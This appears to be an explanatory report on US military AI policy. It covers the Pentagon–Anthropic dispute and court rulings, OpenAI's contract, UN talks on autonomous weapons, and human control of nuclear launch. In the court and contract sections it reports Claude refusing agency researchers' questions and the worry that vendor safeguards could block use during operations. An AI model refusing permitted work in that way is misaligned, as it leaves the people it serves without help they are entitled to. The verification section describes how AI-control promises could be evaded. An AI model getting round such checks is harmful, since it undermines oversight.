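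Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the deadline in a letter to Hegseth a week later. He argued that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that one such accident on an ally's territory might lose the United States its bases or overflight rights there. That would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by feeding false data to a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by software that only recommends targets, which the directive may not cover. His argument usefully adds the possible loss of airfields needed for the next campaign to the harms usually counted.

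The 90 days ended on 3 September. No news outlet seems to have reported a revised directive by early December, although the Pentagon could have finished one without publicising it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest publicly known.

The department has moved faster on organisation. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should start operating by 1 October 2027, with a nominee for commander by 7 January. The milestones she lists concern careers in robotics, purchasing authority and the nomination, not rules for using the weapons. The 2023 directive applies to every combatant command, so it would cover this one.

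Congress could write limits into the annual defence bill, but in early December it apparently had not agreed on a final version for 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the bill would support the new command. Any provisions on autonomous weapons in the Senate committee's version have no legal force unless they survive the negotiations and the President signs the final bill, or Congress overrides a veto.

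Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees from 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House bill on human authority over autonomous weapons will lapse if it has not passed by then, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### The question about missiles

As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael is one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. In early December 2025, he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to imagine that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and an Anthropic model could stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse to help because it prohibited using its models with autonomous weapons.

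*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two accounts of Anthropic's answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei outraged Michael by telling him the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said every version of the contract wording the company had proposed "would enable our models to support missile defense and similar uses". On 24 February 2026, Amodei repeated to Hegseth that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

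Both accounts come from people involved in the dispute. They may be easier to reconcile than either side admits, since Amodei could have given a clumsy answer in conversation while his company offered the exception in writing. The written wording matters more because it would have governed what the Pentagon could do in an attack, but neither side appears to have published the drafts. The spokesman's word "support" is also somewhat ambiguous, because a model can support missile defence by sorting tracks without deciding to fire.

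Michael later gave an example in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a hypersonic missile. That is too little time to phone a software company for permission, so if Amodei did suggest this, it was a bad answer. But the call is unnecessary if the contract allows missile defence in advance.

The example supports automation more than it supports unlimited use of Claude. At ten times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 270 kilometres in 90 seconds. A missile fired from China would already have been in the air for many minutes, so a 90-second window means that the sensors lost track of it or that an enemy fired from much closer. Better sensors could lengthen the window, as a radar aircraft does for a ship. But Michael is right that people would be too slow against a large salvo.

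A language model's role in those 90 seconds is less clear. Existing interceptors rely on radars and specialised fire-control programs, and Amodei considers models like Claude too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic therefore has to explain why missile defence should be an exception, since Claude is no more reliable when the target is a missile. A mistake does less harm in missile defence, at least away from busy airspace. An exception makes sense for that reason, but only if the system passes tests in the airspace where the military will use it. The directive already requires such tests.

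### "All lawful uses"

The dispute extended beyond missile defence. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of its models within three days.

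A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the demand had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons. The official objected to any exceptions, because "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." On this view, an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to consult a supplier's list of forbidden uses. The official also said that the Pentagon has to obey the law whatever Anthropic's policy is.

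No US statute imposes a general ban on autonomous weapons. The law of war limits how forces may use them, but most of the detailed American rules on design, testing and approval are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Accepting "all lawful uses" in February 2026 therefore meant accepting whatever the directive might later allow. Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June.

The Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic comply by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. It also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and keep its products out of defence work. It is odd to make both threats, since the first implies that the military needs Claude and the second implies that the military cannot safely use it.

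Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the next day and made it formal on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days.

### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The courts reached opposite results from largely the same facts.

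| | Federal district court in California | Court of appeals in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, the cause was its refusal of a contract term |
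| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the D.C. Circuit distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting it. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought this law also required a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

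The majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. According to Steptoe, it cited an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic's claim that an operation the Pentagon might carry out would break Claude's terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also held that the department had skipped steps the law required before a designation, but that this did not affect the outcome.

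Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more critical of the evidence. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had fixed the refusals that the court cited. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Almost any AI supplier could be a risk by that reasoning, because every supplier trains its model or updates it.

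The D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the Pentagon could reasonably treat Anthropic's product as a risk. It did not have to find that Anthropic's limits were unwise, which would have been a much harder test for the government to pass. Neither court decided whether a language model is fit to control a weapon.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). News coverage shows no later step in the case. Two days after the government's filing, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full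 court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases lend his prediction some support, but a court rehears only a few of its panels' rulings.

Until the court acts, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law but not under the other law. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

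### What other companies accepted

In February the Pentagon official told Albergotti that xAI, which makes the Grok models, had already agreed to let the military use them in classified settings, and that other leading companies were close to doing so. The official did not give the terms, and xAI, Google and OpenAI did not immediately comment.

OpenAI reached its own agreement at the end of February and published part of the wording. The agreement allows OpenAI's system to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause is much weaker than Anthropic's similar limit. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so in most cases the clause forbids little that Pentagon policy allows.

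Two other terms of OpenAI's agreement may matter more. The published wording cites the directive dated January 2023, and OpenAI has argued that a later, looser version would not relax the contract. If a court agreed, the 2023 testing rules would still bind the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, so they do not run on the drone or missile itself. But a model on a distant server can still assign targets to drones as long as the radio link works.

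OpenAI said it would keep running its own safety software on the system. That may conflict with NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. If the safety software can block a request during an operation, the Pentagon could raise the same objection it raised against Claude.

NSPM-11 also gives all these companies a reason not to follow Anthropic's example. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and this includes work as a subcontractor. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time. Anthropic could therefore lose business under the memorandum even if it wins in court.

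### Who should set the limits

The military argues that it should decide how its AI is used because commanders are responsible for operations and know things about them that no supplier does. Voters can also remove the President, whom commanders serve, but not a company's chief executive. If each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer running a system built from several suppliers' products would have to follow every list at once.

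This is a strong argument against a supplier that can interfere during an attack. A model that refuses to classify an incoming missile would cause a missed attack, a risk that nobody on the ship agreed to. The argument is weaker against a limit that the supplier states before anyone signs, because the Pentagon can then buy a different product and test it in time. Anthropic's contract terms were a limit stated in advance, whereas the refusals at the agency were closer to interference during an attack. The D.C. Circuit counted both against the company.

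A supplier often knows best where its product fails. An aircraft maker specifies a maximum speed, and no air force regards that as a veto over its strategy. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is partly the same kind of limit, because it concerns reliability. That limit could end once tests showed that the model was good enough, and the directive requires tests anyway, so the two sides were closer on this point than their dispute suggests. But better engineering would not remove the ban on mass surveillance, which would require the government to accept a private company's judgment about civil liberties.

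Blacklisting a company is also much harsher than refusing to buy from it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials who served under presidents of both parties. They argue that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also point out that the Pentagon is still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, so the exclusion may deprive the military of something it wants. Someone who thinks Anthropic should have accepted the contract could still agree with them about the penalty.

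Still, suppliers cannot set limits for the whole country. When one company refuses, the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, as it did in February. A supplier may also be unable to see what happens on a classified network, so it would learn of a breach late or not at all.

Congress is better placed than the Pentagon or Anthropic to decide which uses should be off limits. A law would apply to every supplier and still bind the next defense secretary. Lawfare, a national security law publication that Albergotti cites, complained that these terms were being set through "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO" rather than by Congress. The July House bill shows that legislators can require human oversight and still exempt missile defence. Such an exemption would have answered Michael's question without involving Anthropic.

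But Congress passes laws slowly, and their wording might not fit the next weapon. "Missile defence" in a statute could cover both a ship's gun and an orbital interceptor that fires at a rocket over China. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting only supervised defence of a particular place against weapons already heading for it, and by requiring a separate vote for anything wider. The Pentagon would still write the detailed rules and run the tests, and suppliers would still have to disclose what their models cannot do and whether a model might refuse an instruction during an attack.

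## International talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

A law passed by Congress would bind only American forces. Since 2014 governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention does not cover nuclear weapons, and governments' promises about nuclear launch are scattered across policy documents, joint statements and a General Assembly resolution.

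### The convention and its consensus rule

The convention is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state can join without accepting every protocol. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent, because governments banned those weapons before any army had used them widely.

The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In December 2021 most of them wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations. The United States instead proposed spending two years on a code of conduct, which attracted little support. The conference settled for a vague mandate with ten days of talks in 2022.

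Supporters of a treaty could write one among themselves, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. South Africa wants binding rules on autonomous weapons but opposes moving the talks out of the convention, because it brings together states with very different security interests. A treaty without the major powers might stigmatize some autonomous weapons, but it would do little about an arms race among the countries best able to build them.

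### The elements agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the member states asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. He summarised the elements the following week, in a meeting recorded by an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

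- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure that their use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risk from design to use, based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect
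- measures on responsibility and accountability

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The July 2026 draft, which the International Committee of the Red Cross discusses in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would have prohibited using such a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The draft also called for tests in realistic and variable conditions.

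Some of the wording became weaker in the last week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch told delegations on 3 September that he had removed one paragraph because "shall" sounded like treaty language to some of them, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which covered manufacturing among other things. In den Bosch also changed a provision that would have ensured that people understood the weapon, because understanding is hard to guarantee. The new version requires only that people can understand it. This is a real concession, since a weapon with a good manual can be understandable even if the commander using it has never read the manual.

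France listed several subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and technical standards for tests. Reviews of modified weapons matter a great deal when an army updates its software every few months. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires a new review when most kinds of autonomous weapon get substantially different algorithms, so it is more specific on this point than the international text.

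The elements are not binding. Türkiye stated for the record that they create no new legal obligations and do not require constant, direct human control. The group recommended that the review conference endorse them without prejudging later discussions.

### How the texts treat missile defence

The agreed characterisation probably includes a ship's gun that fires at missiles by itself. Before the group adopted the text, in den Bosch explained in another United Nations transcript that the test is what a system can do, not its primary function or the purpose of its design. The group had considered proposals based on function and purpose but had not adopted them. A navy therefore could not exclude Phalanx simply by calling it defensive.

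China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" when most states wanted to delete it, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes draft wording under which a system still counts even if it is used only against objects. Under that wording, a navy could not exempt a gun by arguing that it is not lethal because it is used only against unmanned missiles. Phalanx can also kill the crew of an aircraft.

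A weapon may fall outside the characterisation if people have chosen a "specific group of targets" for it, but in den Bosch explained that people must have identified the group themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system picks does not count as a specific group. A captain who lets Aegis fire at anything flying low and fast from the north-east has approved a class of targets, so the ship is using an autonomous weapon.

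This does not make the automatic mode illegal. Italy said people can exercise the required control "directly or indirectly", which probably covers a captain who sets the sector and speed limits and keeps a veto. Türkiye also recorded its understanding that the text allows autonomous functions within limits a human has already authorised, including for self-protection.

The Red Cross wanted two additions, both of which would still allow automatic missile interception. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to target only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it was gone by July. Neither addition distinguishes defence from attack, since a drone that finds and attacks tanks on its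 own could comply with both. To restrict such a drone, the Red Cross would rely on other rules, such as the requirement to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Red Cross said 163 states supported it, according to A News. A year earlier the committee had approved a more cautious resolution, which called for the convention to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The committee vote on that resolution was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous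 weapons systems* (2025). The call for rules has become more direct without losing support, but Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations and cannot override the convention's consensus rule.

The convention's review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November after five days. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 states that supported a treaty during the conference. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference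 agreed on "develop".

The new mandate runs through 2027 and 2028. The experts will develop an instrument on how to apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. News accounts mention no special treatment for missile defence in either the October resolution or the new mandate.

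Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The group has progressed from listing elements to developing an instrument. But any state that opposes a treaty now can block one in 2028, and the mandate does not change its reasons for opposing one.

### Why governments disagree

The United States argues that the experts need more time and more detailed legal and technical work. In September it asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions and specialised subgroups. It also wants states to exchange information voluntarily about how they apply the law. The request for technical work is reasonable, since the group took years to agree even on a characterisation. But while the United States maintains that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026), it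 listed how that law applies to these weapons among the questions still needing work.

Russia sees no convincing case for additional preventive bans on autonomous weapons. It argues that humanitarian law already applies to them in full and that they could reduce some of the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own form of control. That would make a violation nearly impossible to prove, because a state could always describe its existing practice as the form it had chosen.

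China's position is less clear. In September it welcomed the experts' report and supported the continued development of rules, but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 countries calling for new law, but noted that China wanted to restrict only the use of the weapons. A ban on use would let China continue to develop and build them. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, along with the United States, Russia and Israel, declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in 2026.

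By August 2026, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, and that different national interpretations could undermine the law. Panama proposed limiting the meetings to at most five days if the group was only going to repeat itself. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology.

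The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The weapon might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The Red Cross also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons. This fear is most convincing for cheap drones that target people. It is much less convincing for a ship's missile defence, which is expensive and of little use to a criminal gang. A ban on targeting people could therefore address the fear without restricting automatic interception.

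### Pledges on nuclear launch

The American pledge to keep a human in the loop began as a minor addition to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Chris McGuire recalls in the ChinaTalk discussion that he suggested such a pledge in mid-2021, after a national commission on AI had recommended limits. Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and he thinks it got into the review partly because they had more important things to argue about. Britain and France made similar commitments in 2022.

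In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, was pleased to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting but would not call it an agreement. The next month Congress added to the annual defence act a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

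| Text | What it covers | AI in warning and advice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | A human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop nuclear use | Possibly covered by "informing", which has no clear limits | National policy |
| British and French commitments, 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Possibly covered, with the same uncertainty | National policy |
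| US defence act, December 2024 | Nuclear safeguards, including checks on orders and positive human action to carry them out | No explicit rule | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | Political statement |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications | Partly covered, depending on where command systems end | Recommendation |
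| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on AI and a channel for incidents | No announced limits | Political arrangement |

The General Assembly resolution has the widest scope. It demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations account of the December 2025 session. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Mexico and other states proposed it. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

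The American vote can be consistent with the American pledge because the pledge requires a person only for actions critical to a presidential decision, while the resolution applies to the whole command system. A government could support the first and still object to the second, for example because it wants software to reroute messages automatically when an attack cuts a line. However, the resolution calls for control *and oversight*, which a government could interpret loosely enough to allow automatic rerouting.

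The US–China dialogue is the newest of these arrangements. The United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Neither government appears to have published a commitment on nuclear launch as part of the dialogue.

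A government could claim that an automatic system like the one Lowther and McGiffin propose satisfied the Biden–Xi statement because the president had chosen each response, however long ago. The system would be much harder to reconcile with the posture review or the defence act, which both call for human involvement in carrying out the decision. A system like Perimeter, whose duty officers can refuse to launch, fits all of these texts more easily.

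None of the pledges clearly limits the software that helps a president decide. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, reports that the commander of American nuclear forces described AI in March 2026 as "now integral" to his command's mission. Kimball warned that AI could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. The Biden–Xi statement would allow software to choose the targets for every option on the president's list, so that the president made the final choice only among plans the software had shaped.

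### Why compliance is hard to verify

Nuclear arms treaties have traditionally limited things the other side can count. Satellites can photograph a silo, and inspectors can check how many warheads a missile carries. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals this way, expired in early 2026.

Inspectors have much less to count when they verify a promise of human control. A system that waits for a person's decision can use the same missile, bunker and computer as one that does not. The difference may be a few lines of code or one setting, which a country could change after the inspectors leave. Even if the software stays the same, inspectors cannot tell from it whether an officer examines a warning or approves it by habit. They could look at the code and training records, but governments keep these secret, with good reason, because knowing the code might help an enemy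 attack the system.

A software inspection might reveal little about whether a country is complying with a limit. In an invented example, the probability that a country is complying is 50 per cent before the inspection. A compliant country passes 99 per cent of inspections, and a cheating country passes 95 per cent because it installs the approved version for the day. A pass then raises the probability of compliance only to 51 per cent. If cheating meant building extra silos, a cheating country might pass only 30 per cent of inspections, and a pass would raise the probability to about 77 per cent.

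Each side could regularly give the other a digital fingerprint of its system logs, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if someone altered them later. After an accident, a government could open the relevant log and show that it had not rewritten it. This would not prove that the original log was true or complete, and a government might refuse to open it when the evidence was most needed.

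Verification matters less when a country would gain little from cheating. A country with secure submarines has little reason to automate its nuclear launches, so it might keep a promise not to do so even if nobody could check. A country that fears losing its silos and leaders in a first strike has more to gain from cheating, so its promise is less credible without verification.

Cheating is more tempting with conventional weapons than with nuclear launch, because automation can win a fight. A government might promise that people will approve every drone strike, then remove that step once a war starts and the enemy jams its radio links. Other governments could watch for strikes that continue despite jamming, but a jammed drone might also be flying towards a target that a person chose before takeoff. Investigators would need records from both the drone and its control station to tell whether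 a person had approved the strike.

### Proposed measures and the objections to them

The summary of *AI and Nuclear Command*, a November 2026 article from the Arms Control Association, calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The measures under discussion range from modest exchanges of information to limits on what software may do.

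A sensible first step would be for governments to agree on definitions, including whether a decision made months before an attack counts as human control and which kinds of advice count as "informing" a president. This could take years. Governments can also treat anything just outside a definition as permitted, so each definition should come with examples of hard cases, such as a program that discards supposed false alarms before an officer sees them.

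States could also exchange information about procedures. The United States suggested voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India wants a forum for comparing national practice. Nuclear-armed states could likewise explain which steps in a launch require a person and what crews do when sensors disagree. Details of how long each step takes might help an enemy plan an attack, so governments would share only part of what a sceptic wants to know. Türkiye has already rejected any duty to hand over source code or training data. Without access to the systems, other states would have to judge the explanations partly by whether they matched exercises and known incidents.

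An incident channel is easier to set up because neither side has to reveal its software. If an autonomous drone crossed a border because of a fault, its owner could call before the other side responded. The owner might be lying, and the call might not get through. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel is therefore most useful if both sides have agreed what they will report and who must answer, and have practised using it.

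Nuclear-armed states could go further by limiting particular functions. They could promise that no software will be able to produce a valid launch order, and that a person must perform a physical step, such as entering a code kept outside the computer. They could still use AI to analyse sensor data. The limit would mainly constrain a country that wanted automatic retaliation, and that country's compliance would also be the hardest to trust.

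A second limit could apply to warnings. States could agree that an AI assessment alone would never be enough to justify a launch, and that crews must always be able to see the separate sensor readings behind it. This would let software help assess warnings, as McGuire wants, without making it the only source. The rule would still be very hard to verify, but a country would have good reason to follow it even if its rivals did not, because its leaders would be less likely to act on a false alarm.
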